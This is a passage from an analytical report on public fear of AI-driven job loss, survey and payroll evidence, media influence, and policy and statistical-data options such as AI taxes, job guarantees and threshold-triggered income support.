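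- People in occupations with higher exposure scores are more afraid, whether or not they use AI.
- Users with above-median fear are more likely to use AI for technical work such as programming (17%, compared with 13% of those with below-median fear). They are less likely to use it for writing (34%, compared with 49%).

People whose drafts improve with AI may see it as an assistant, while those who watch it write working code may see it as a possible replacement.

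Most of the fear must have another source, however. People who don't use AI at work still put their risk at 18%, only 7 points below those who do. These non-users may have tried AI at home, but they have not seen it do their job. Hours of use explain little of the 7-point difference, since the median user's five hours a week with AI correspond to only 1.6 points.

The evidence on tasks is also limited. Software developers and programmers who use AI at work put their risk at 26%, barely above the average for all users, which suggests that seeing AI write code isn't especially frightening. Among occupations that often use AI for writing, the average ranges from 4% for college health teachers to 38% for marketing agents, though the survey included only 17 of these teachers and 14 marketing agents. Fear seems to depend on the occupation as well as the task.

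These are also comparisons between different people at one time, so the cause could run the other way. A worker who fears being replaced may practice with AI to stay employable, and a company that plans to cut staff may push its employees to use AI. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study of attitudes to work and politics, also raises the possibility that people who are generally pessimistic or politically alienated may be quicker to see AI as a threat to their jobs.

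In Makridis's Gallup study, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as those who used it a few times a month or year to fear that their job would disappear within five years. The study surveys the same workers repeatedly, which helps control for stable differences between them, such as a gloomy temperament, but not for changes that affect both AI use and fear, such as a new manager who introduces AI and freezes hiring.

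The study also found that the link between frequent use and fear was much weaker among workers who felt respected or thought their organization cared about their wellbeing. Workers seem to be judging what their employer will do with AI as well as what it can do, since the quality of management should matter little if fear came only from seeing AI's abilities. Gallup sells management advice, so it has an interest in this finding. The weaker link may also reflect safer jobs at well-run companies.

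### How applicants notice weak hiring first

Unemployment and layoff figures are poor guides to how hard it is to find a job. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 job openings each month, and employers then cut the openings to 75. An applicant's chance of getting a job falls from 10% to 7.5%. If the people who miss out are students or already have other jobs, the unemployment rate may not change. But all 1,000 applicants face worse odds, and they tell their friends and parents.

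*Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that 48% of adults told Pew in early October 2026 that they were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs, up from 27% in July 2022. In September, workers put their chance of finding a new job within three months of a layoff at 46%, close to the lowest level the New York Fed has recorded. Yet new claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 a week for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s. Workers were secure in their jobs while people without jobs struggled to find them, so questions about layoffs and about finding work would give opposite impressions of the same labor market.

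Beliefs have changed most among the young, the group with the clearest measured job losses. The share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose 12 points, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, compared with 5 points among people 65 and over. In Gallup's survey, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds expecting AI to reduce jobs rose 13 points in a year. This is some evidence that beliefs respond to real conditions, but it isn't conclusive, because Gallup also found a 9-point rise among people aged 45 to 59, for whom the payroll data show no comparable loss.

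Applicants can correctly sense that hiring is weak but misjudge the cause. Employers rarely tell rejected applicants whether the reason was AI, interest rates or a stronger candidate. In HRD America's *AI jobs apocalypse?*, Erika McEntarfer, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said that young people's difficulties reflect a decline in hiring across all kinds of occupations more than AI. She also noted that automated résumé screening and AI interviewers have become commonplace. Applicants who are rejected after an AI interview could easily conclude that AI took the job, even if the employer hired another person.

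Dissatisfaction with the economy in general may add to the pessimism. Rosenberg (2026), in *Shockingly Weak Jobs Report Shows Growth Stalled in November*, reports that hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought less than it had a year earlier.

### News coverage and executives' predictions

Most people cannot directly observe the national labor market, so they rely partly on the news. One layoff announcement that mentions AI can reach millions of readers. News outlets rarely report on the roughly five million people whom US employers hire in a typical month, or on a company quietly canceling a graduate hiring program. Coverage can therefore exaggerate AI layoffs while overlooking displacement through reduced hiring.

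*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared news stories about AI across world regions and found that North American outlets emphasized caution more than outlets elsewhere. Much of the difference disappeared once the study accounted for the more negative tone of North American coverage, which suggests that the difference reflects regional habits of journalism as well as views about AI.

Showing that such coverage changes beliefs is harder. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites earlier studies and polls in which public attitudes to new technologies resembled the news media's stance. But journalists and the public may be reacting to the same events, and editors may choose stories that suit an already worried audience. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, reports that people who understood AI less were more susceptible to negative framing.

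Ignorance is nonetheless a poor explanation for the recent change in opinion. The share of Americans who told Gallup they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, while attitudes became more negative. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People may misjudge their own knowledge, but if fear came mainly from unfamiliarity, one would expect the opposite pattern.

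Blue-collar workers were about as likely as white-collar workers to tell Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities (73% and 71%), although AI exposure is concentrated in office work. This suggests that people get their expectations from a shared source such as the news. But the question was about jobs for everyone, so a plumber could expect losses among accountants without feeling threatened.

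Brookings suggests that journalists, researchers and consultants who write about AI and jobs may have a "narrator's bias" because they can see AI doing parts of their own work. This was less true a decade ago, when automation threatened factory and routine office jobs. The hypothesis is plausible, but Brookings does not measure how much this bias affects research or reporting.

Evidence on the influence of executives is weaker still. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and several large companies linked layoffs to AI. In the same period, the first version of the ADP study appeared, hiring stayed weak and AI systems improved. Any of these could have contributed to the 14-point rise, and two polls aren't enough to separate their effects. Hartley and colleagues describe executives' warnings and corporate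 layoffs as background to workers' fears, but do not test whether hearing about them makes people more afraid.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning workers to see an executive's forecast, the latest layoff statistics or nothing, then asking all of them how likely they think they are to lose their jobs. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

### The studies behind the headlines

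TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviews 28 of the research publications most widely cited in news articles and opinion pieces. TechEquity, an advocacy group concerned with the technology industry's effects on workers, classified 13 of them as finding that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement. It classified another 13 as finding it unclear whether, when or how AI will displace jobs, and two as expecting new jobs to offset any losses.

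More than half of the 13 studies that find significant displacement used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. TechEquity objects that AI models and non-experts may judge real work badly, that a job is more than a list of separate tasks, and that employers may not replace a worker just because AI can do the work. These criticisms are reasonable when such judgments, known as exposure scores, are used as forecasts, but some researchers compare the scores with employment records.

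The count is less informative than it looks because its first category combines "is causing" with "will cause", mixing measurements of the present with predictions. Labor statistics can check only the measurements. Counting studies also gives a small, imprecise one the same weight as a large one. TechEquity selected all 28 studies because the media cite them widely, and 15 of them do not find significant displacement, which conflicts with its claim that the more cautious studies don't make headlines.

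TechEquity also goes beyond its evidence when it tells readers that in many cases they are losing out to a story about AI rather than to AI itself, and that employers benefit from the idea that AI is unstoppable. Companies do have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. But uncertainty about displacement is not evidence that it isn't happening, and taking the review as reassurance would be a mistake as common as the alarm it criticizes.

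### Common misreadings

Some of the gap between beliefs and statistics comes from accurate figures that people misunderstand.

| Misreading | Correction |
|---|---|
| An exposure score is a forecast of job losses. | Job losses also depend on whether employers adopt AI and whether customers want more output. |
| The 19% gap for young workers in ADP's data means that 19% of their jobs disappeared. | Their employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11%. The rest of the gap comes from growth in other occupations. |
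| Announced AI layoffs add up to all the jobs lost to AI. | Announcements include cuts planned for later years and cuts that AI did not cause. They leave out hires that employers never made. |
| A fall in the number of "computer programmers" is a fall in the number of people who write software. | That occupation code covers about one in seven of them. Some programmers may only have changed job title. |
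| "No widespread displacement" means that AI has had no effect on jobs. | The data still allow for losses of a few percent across exposed occupations and much larger ones among young workers. |

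## How mistaken beliefs could shape policy and what better data would change

Governments will make decisions about AI and jobs before economists agree on what is happening. They could respond to displacement that isn't happening or overlook real job losses. Both errors are possible because current data rule out mass job loss across exposed occupations but not severe losses among young people.

### Acting on displacement that is not happening

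In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for a tax on AI to pay for a mass employment program. He cited a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that unemployment would reach the scale of the Great Depression within five years, and layoffs that companies such as Intuit attributed to AI. Nobody can check the forecast yet, and the layoff announcements show only the reasons employers chose to give.

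If AI isn't displacing workers, taxing it saves no jobs and makes a useful tool more expensive. If employers have stopped hiring graduates because of interest rates or remote work, a tax on AI won't make them start again. The employment program could still help those graduates, so the tax is the part of the plan that depends most on AI being the cause.

Some proposals would restrict AI directly. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how parties in 33 parliaments approach AI and work, lists moratoria and robot taxes among the options. The hours that workers report saving with AI equal the labor of about 3.5 million jobs. A complete ban would lose all of those savings, but it could protect anywhere from no jobs to about 3.5 million, depending on how many of the saved hours employers would otherwise have turned into job cuts.

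Retraining is less drastic, but it can steer people away from work that employers still want done. Goldschlag cites a Gallup survey in which 42% of bachelor's students said AI had already led them to give a "fair amount" of thought to their choice of major. If many of them avoid accounting because they wrongly expect it to disappear, employers will be short of accountants.

The cost of a job guarantee depends less on forecasts, because the government would pay only the people who took the jobs and wouldn't have to choose a displacement estimate in advance. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) reports that Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for guaranteed jobs paying at least $25 an hour. Full-time work at that wage costs $52,000 a year per person, before supervision and materials. Wages would total about $11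 billion a year if all 208,000 people in Goldman Sachs's count of AI layoffs took such jobs, and $182 billion if 3.5 million people did. But many people would take the jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, so the total could be much larger than any estimate of displacement implies.

### Missing displacement that is happening

A legislator could also make the opposite error, concluding from an accurate unemployment rate of 4.0% that AI has done no harm and that help can wait. In the imaginary occupation where hiring fell by a quarter, each year of waiting would leave another 50,000 people without the jobs they would otherwise have had.

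A government that acts can also miss graduates who never got a job, since unemployment insurance does little for them. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* offers a costed scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. Any insurance that pays out only when a job ends would also miss these graduates.

Trade provides a precedent. Beech notes that trade shocks displaced millions of US workers over five decades, and that both the data and the policies for responding were inadequate. If Congress had based the scale of its help on the reasons employers gave for mass layoffs, it would have planned for only about a seventh of the job losses that researchers later linked to Chinese imports.

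Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, worries about a response that pays people without giving them work. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, argues that if AI causes major job loss, the goal should be full employment, not a universal basic income or an "AI dividend" paid equally to everyone. Sperling gives four reasons:

- Work provides purpose and social connection, which a payment does not.
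- When jobs are plentiful, workers can bargain for a larger share of the gains from AI.
- Equal payments to everyone would use up money that could create jobs.
- Many needs in care, education and public services are unmet, and people could be paid to meet them.

The bargaining argument is strong, because a worker with two offers can refuse the worse one. The evidence for the argument about purpose is weaker. Sperling points to the poor health and higher mortality of the long-term unemployed, but they have lost their income as well as their work, so their experience can't show that a job is better than a payment of the same size. Sperling also cites research on the Civilian Conservation Corps, a 1930s jobs program whose participants lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. But this was one program for young men during a depression, and its results may not apply to displaced office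 workers.

A full employment policy also needs a measure of full employment. The United States is already close to full employment as measured by the unemployment rate, so a policy aimed at that rate alone would do nothing for the young people in occupations exposed to AI who are struggling to get hired.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026) argues for starting to act without knowing which forecast is right, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* likewise rejects uncertainty as an excuse for delay. This argument is convincing for policies that help people whatever caused their trouble, such as better unemployment insurance. It is much less convincing for a tax on AI or a moratorium, which can do more good than harm only if AI is the cause. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the options into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts",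 and justifying a brake requires much more evidence than justifying a buffer.

### Whether information about job loss changes policy preferences

Mistaken beliefs matter for policy only if they change what people demand or what politicians do. Several experiments have tested whether beliefs change what people demand by giving randomly chosen people different information.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read a fictitious political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

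| Statement | Change in the share wanting intervention |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic: fewer jobs and worse conditions | +6.7 points |
| Balanced: an uncertain future | +4.0 points |
| Optimistic: new jobs and higher productivity | −2.6 points |

The pessimistic statement also promised to protect workers, so the experiment tested a political message and not only a belief about jobs. The statement's effect on support for particular policies was less clear. All three statements raised support for redistribution slightly and by similar amounts, which suggests that merely bringing up the subject had an effect. But support for taxing robots was higher among those who read the pessimistic statement than among those who read the optimistic one.

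Almost 43% of respondents said they intended to sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% of the sample did so on the petition website. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have reason to hesitate before making AI a campaign issue.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, these forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment than a control group that read no forecast, but did not change their support for universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining.

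Reassurance doesn't reliably change policy preferences either. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. One group read about a study that had found no net job loss from industrial robots. This slightly reduced their concern about overall unemployment, by 0.15 standard deviations, mostly among people pessimistic about technology. Yet the pessimists did not change their policy demands. Optimists wanted less intervention, and people with neutral views wanted slightly more.

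Information about a person's own occupation may matter more. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told US workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. Battiston and colleagues describe another experiment, by Anelli and colleagues, in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. The results on redistribution differ, so it isn't clear which policies people come to favor when they see a threat to their own jobs.

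A study described by Northeastern University presented 6,000 Americans and Canadians with random scenarios of job loss from AI or offshoring. When they compared policy responses, retraining was by far the most popular, across party lines.

None of these experiments tested whether learning what current labor statistics show about AI changes policy preferences. A planned Japanese experiment, registered as *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, comes closer. It would ask members of a national panel how many of every 100 workers are in jobs highly exposed to AI, then test whether such beliefs affect demand for redistribution. But the question is about exposure, which many people could mistake for job loss.

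### Documented influence and conjecture

Several proposals openly rely on beliefs or early findings about AI and jobs. Casar cites an executive's forecast, and Sperling cites the Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected fewer job opportunities. *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) uses the ADP payroll study and the Census Bureau's study of college majors to argue for federal action on behalf of young workers. Its subtitle refers to "massive scarring from AI", although neither study establishes that AI caused all of the decline it found.

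On May 21, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order to prepare workers and businesses for potential disruption by AI (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026). The order is evidence that concern about future job loss has influenced policy, but not that state officials believed mass displacement had already happened.

It is conjecture that public fear will produce heavy taxes on AI or strict limits on it. Battiston and colleagues found that automation and AI did not feature prominently in party platforms and social media posts in Europe and the United States. *Meeting the Coming Wave* leaves open whether parties take up citizens' preferences about the pace of technological change. It is also conjecture that low unemployment has made legislators complacent. To document either effect, researchers would need to show that legislators changed position after seeing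 a poll or a statistic, not just that they quoted one.

### Policies that start when an indicator crosses a threshold

A government unsure whether AI will displace workers can pass a law now that takes effect only if displacement occurs. Reason's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that AI companies should help build displacement indicators and "self-activating triggers" instead of designing a new social contract themselves.

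US unemployment insurance already has an automatic trigger for extending benefits. A state must extend them when the share of covered workers claiming benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. The trigger is fast because states count claims every week, but it would not respond if AI displaced workers by reducing hiring.

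A policy that triggers income support when AI displaces workers would need a data series that covers particular occupations. Suppose an occupation has 1,000,000 workers at the end of 2026 and then loses 5,000 a month, or 0.5% of its original size, because workplaces change their mix of staff. Suppose also that a law starts income support when official figures show a 6% fall. The actual fall reaches 6% at the end of December 2027, but the date support starts depends on the series named in the law.

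| Series named in the law | First figure to show a 6% fall | When that figure appears | Actual fall by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payroll company's records | December 2027 | Late January 2028 | 6.5% |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), if they recorded occupation | Fourth quarter of 2027 | End of June 2028 | 9% |
| The same, if first estimates show one point too little decline | First quarter of 2028 | End of September 2028 | 10.5% |
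| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | May 2029 | Around the end of March 2030 | 19.5% |

The OEWS is slowest because each estimate combines three years of survey responses. With equal weights, its May 2028 estimate would show a fall of about 3%, and its May 2029 estimate about 7%. The newer weighting raises these to roughly 4% and 9%, which doesn't change the start date. Another 130,000 jobs disappear between the earliest start date and the latest.

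The table leaves out the Current Population Survey (CPS) because a policy that relied on it would start on a largely random date. The survey interviews only about 300 people in an occupation of this size each month. Even if employment had not changed, in any given month it would have nearly a one in five chance of showing a fall of 6% or more from the previous year's average, so the policy could easily start before any jobs were lost.

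The fastest series isn't necessarily the best one. The gap for young workers, for example, was much larger in ADP's payroll records than in national data. Lawmakers could require two series to agree before a policy takes effect, which would prevent some false starts but delay the policy until the slower series showed the same change.

Revisions to job figures can change whether a policy should have started. Suppose a program begins when the information industry loses 50,000 jobs in a year. Early 2026 figures would have triggered it, but the preliminary benchmark later suggested that the industry had not lost those jobs. Now suppose a program begins when national job growth falls below 400,000 a year. The first figure for 2025 (584,000) would not have triggered it, but the revised figure (181,000) would have.

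Corrected labor figures can be revised again. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, pointed out that new tax data due in December could bring "revisions to revisions". A law that bases payments on such figures therefore has to specify whether the first figure or a later one counts, and whether people must repay money they received because of a mistaken estimate.

A law also has to define the workers it covers. It could use the official classification in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). But a fall in employment among exposed workers would not show that AI caused it, which matters a great deal for a tax on AI, though little for income support.

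### What each data reform would newly detect

Most of the proposed reforms would build on existing surveys and records.

| Reform | What it would newly detect | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation in unemployment insurance wage records | Hires, separations and jobs by age and occupation nationwide | The cause, and the self-employed |
| AI questions in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Hires and layoffs at employers that use AI | Workers' ages and occupations |
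| AI questions in the CPS | How unemployment and hours differ between AI users and non-users | Effects on small groups |
| Firm surveys linked to employee records | Whether employers that adopt AI hire fewer young people | Losses at firms whose competitors adopt AI |
| Data from AI companies | How much AI each business buys | Use through other companies' software |
| Compulsory reports of AI layoffs | Layoffs that employers attribute to AI but never announce | Causes that employers don't know or won't admit |

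Adding occupation to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) would come closest to testing the claim about entry-level jobs directly. Goldschlag describes two ways to do it. The Census Bureau could match wage records to the occupations people write on their income tax returns, or states could require employers to report occupations in their unemployment insurance filings, as Washington state now does. Tax returns already cover the whole country, but people file them once a year, so a change of occupation in March might not appear until the following spring. Employers' filings would be faster, but fifty states would have to agree on how to code occupations. With either method, a change in job title could still be misread as a lost job.

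Goldschlag also proposes linking these records to the National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states forward the reports at least twice a month. If AI displaces workers mainly by reducing hiring, the linked data could show it months before the QWI do.

JOLTS could ask employers whether they use AI, or how many of their hires and layoffs were due to AI. The first question is more useful because managers can answer it without estimating how many people they would have hired or laid off without AI. Researchers can then compare employers that use AI with those that don't. A count of layoffs due to AI would be easier to report in the news, but harder to trust because it would depend on those estimates.

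Questions in the CPS would let researchers compare AI use, age and employment for the same people, instead of relying on exposure scores. But the sample would still be small, and Goldschlag thinks the survey is poorly suited to finding out why people were laid off or hired.

Linking firm surveys to employee records would do the most to settle whether the employers that adopt AI are the ones cutting junior jobs. It would allow a US version of the Danish study with far more employers than it had. The Annual Business Survey covers 300,000 to 850,000 businesses, depending on the year, but it doesn't ask about AI every year, and the answers are about two years old when published. The biweekly business survey is faster, but few firms respond. Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers would still need to check whether adopters' junior hiring was already falling before they adopted it.

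Records from AI companies could show how intensively a business uses AI, including automated systems that no employee operates. Statistical agencies could match the AI companies' business customers to tax records under existing confidentiality rules. But the AI companies would have to agree, and they could withdraw if the results hurt their interests.

### The case against asking employers for the cause

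If companies had to report AI layoffs, the data would include cuts they now make quietly, but managers would be no better informed. The Congressional Research Service argues that asking about causes can't replace measuring how firms adopt AI, how it changes tasks and how employment changes in each occupation.

Requiring companies to report AI layoffs could also reverse the bias in how they explain layoffs. Today a company can please investors by crediting AI for its layoffs. If a report could lead to a tax or a public hearing, the company would have reason to call the layoffs a restructuring. Reported AI layoffs might then fall while actual displacement rose.

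A more modest reform would gather existing layoff notices in one national file. Employers send these notices to state and local governments, which, according to Beech, don't share them with the federal government. The file would give the date, place and size of large layoffs without requiring anyone to name a cause.

New occupation codes would help too. The Congressional Research Service notes that data scientists had no separate code until 2018 and that the next version of the occupational classification is due in 2028. Until then, jobs that AI creates may be counted only in broad residual categories, which could make net losses look larger than they are.

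### Where the bills and plans stand

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called on the statistical agencies to study AI's effects on the labor market and proposed an AI Workforce Research Hub to coordinate the work. In 2026, Goldschlag described the Hub as a goal of the plan and two bills in Congress, so it was not yet an established source of data.

In March 2026, a bipartisan group of senators sent a nonbinding letter to the heads of the statistical agencies. They suggested asking businesses how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to their use of AI, and adding occupation to JOLTS. Goldschlag supports the first idea but thinks occupation belongs in the QWI, which have far more records and would not burden employers with a longer form.

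Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed a bill to track the number of jobs lost to AI. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported in July that a bipartisan pair of senators was still pushing for more and better data. By late 2026, the bill had not made this reporting mandatory.

### The state of the statistical agencies

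Response rates have fallen for both household and employer surveys, and adding questions could lower them further, making the new data less useful. Reusing existing records avoids this problem, but agencies still need staff to clean and link them. Budget cuts would also reduce what current surveys can detect. For example, cutting a survey's sample by a tenth widens its margins of error by about 5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is already replacing monthly JOLTS estimates for individual states with yearly ones, which will make it harder to notice a sudden change in a state such as California.

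The agencies' independence is also in doubt. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer as commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a jobs report with large downward revisions, and alleged without evidence that the figures were rigged. Large revisions are a normal result of replacing survey estimates with more complete records. Berger, a labor economist, wrote in September 2026 that the risk of political tampering with the statistical agencies was rising. That warning concerns the future and is not evidence that anyone has altered a published figure.

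If a published statistic automatically triggered billions of dollars in aid, officials would have a stronger motive to influence it, and people who lost out would have more reason to allege interference. Publishing the method and release dates in advance makes interference easier to spot.

Gaps in the data, like the one left by the 2025 shutdown, are a more immediate danger. Berger noted in September 2026 that Congress had removed the risk of another shutdown only until December.
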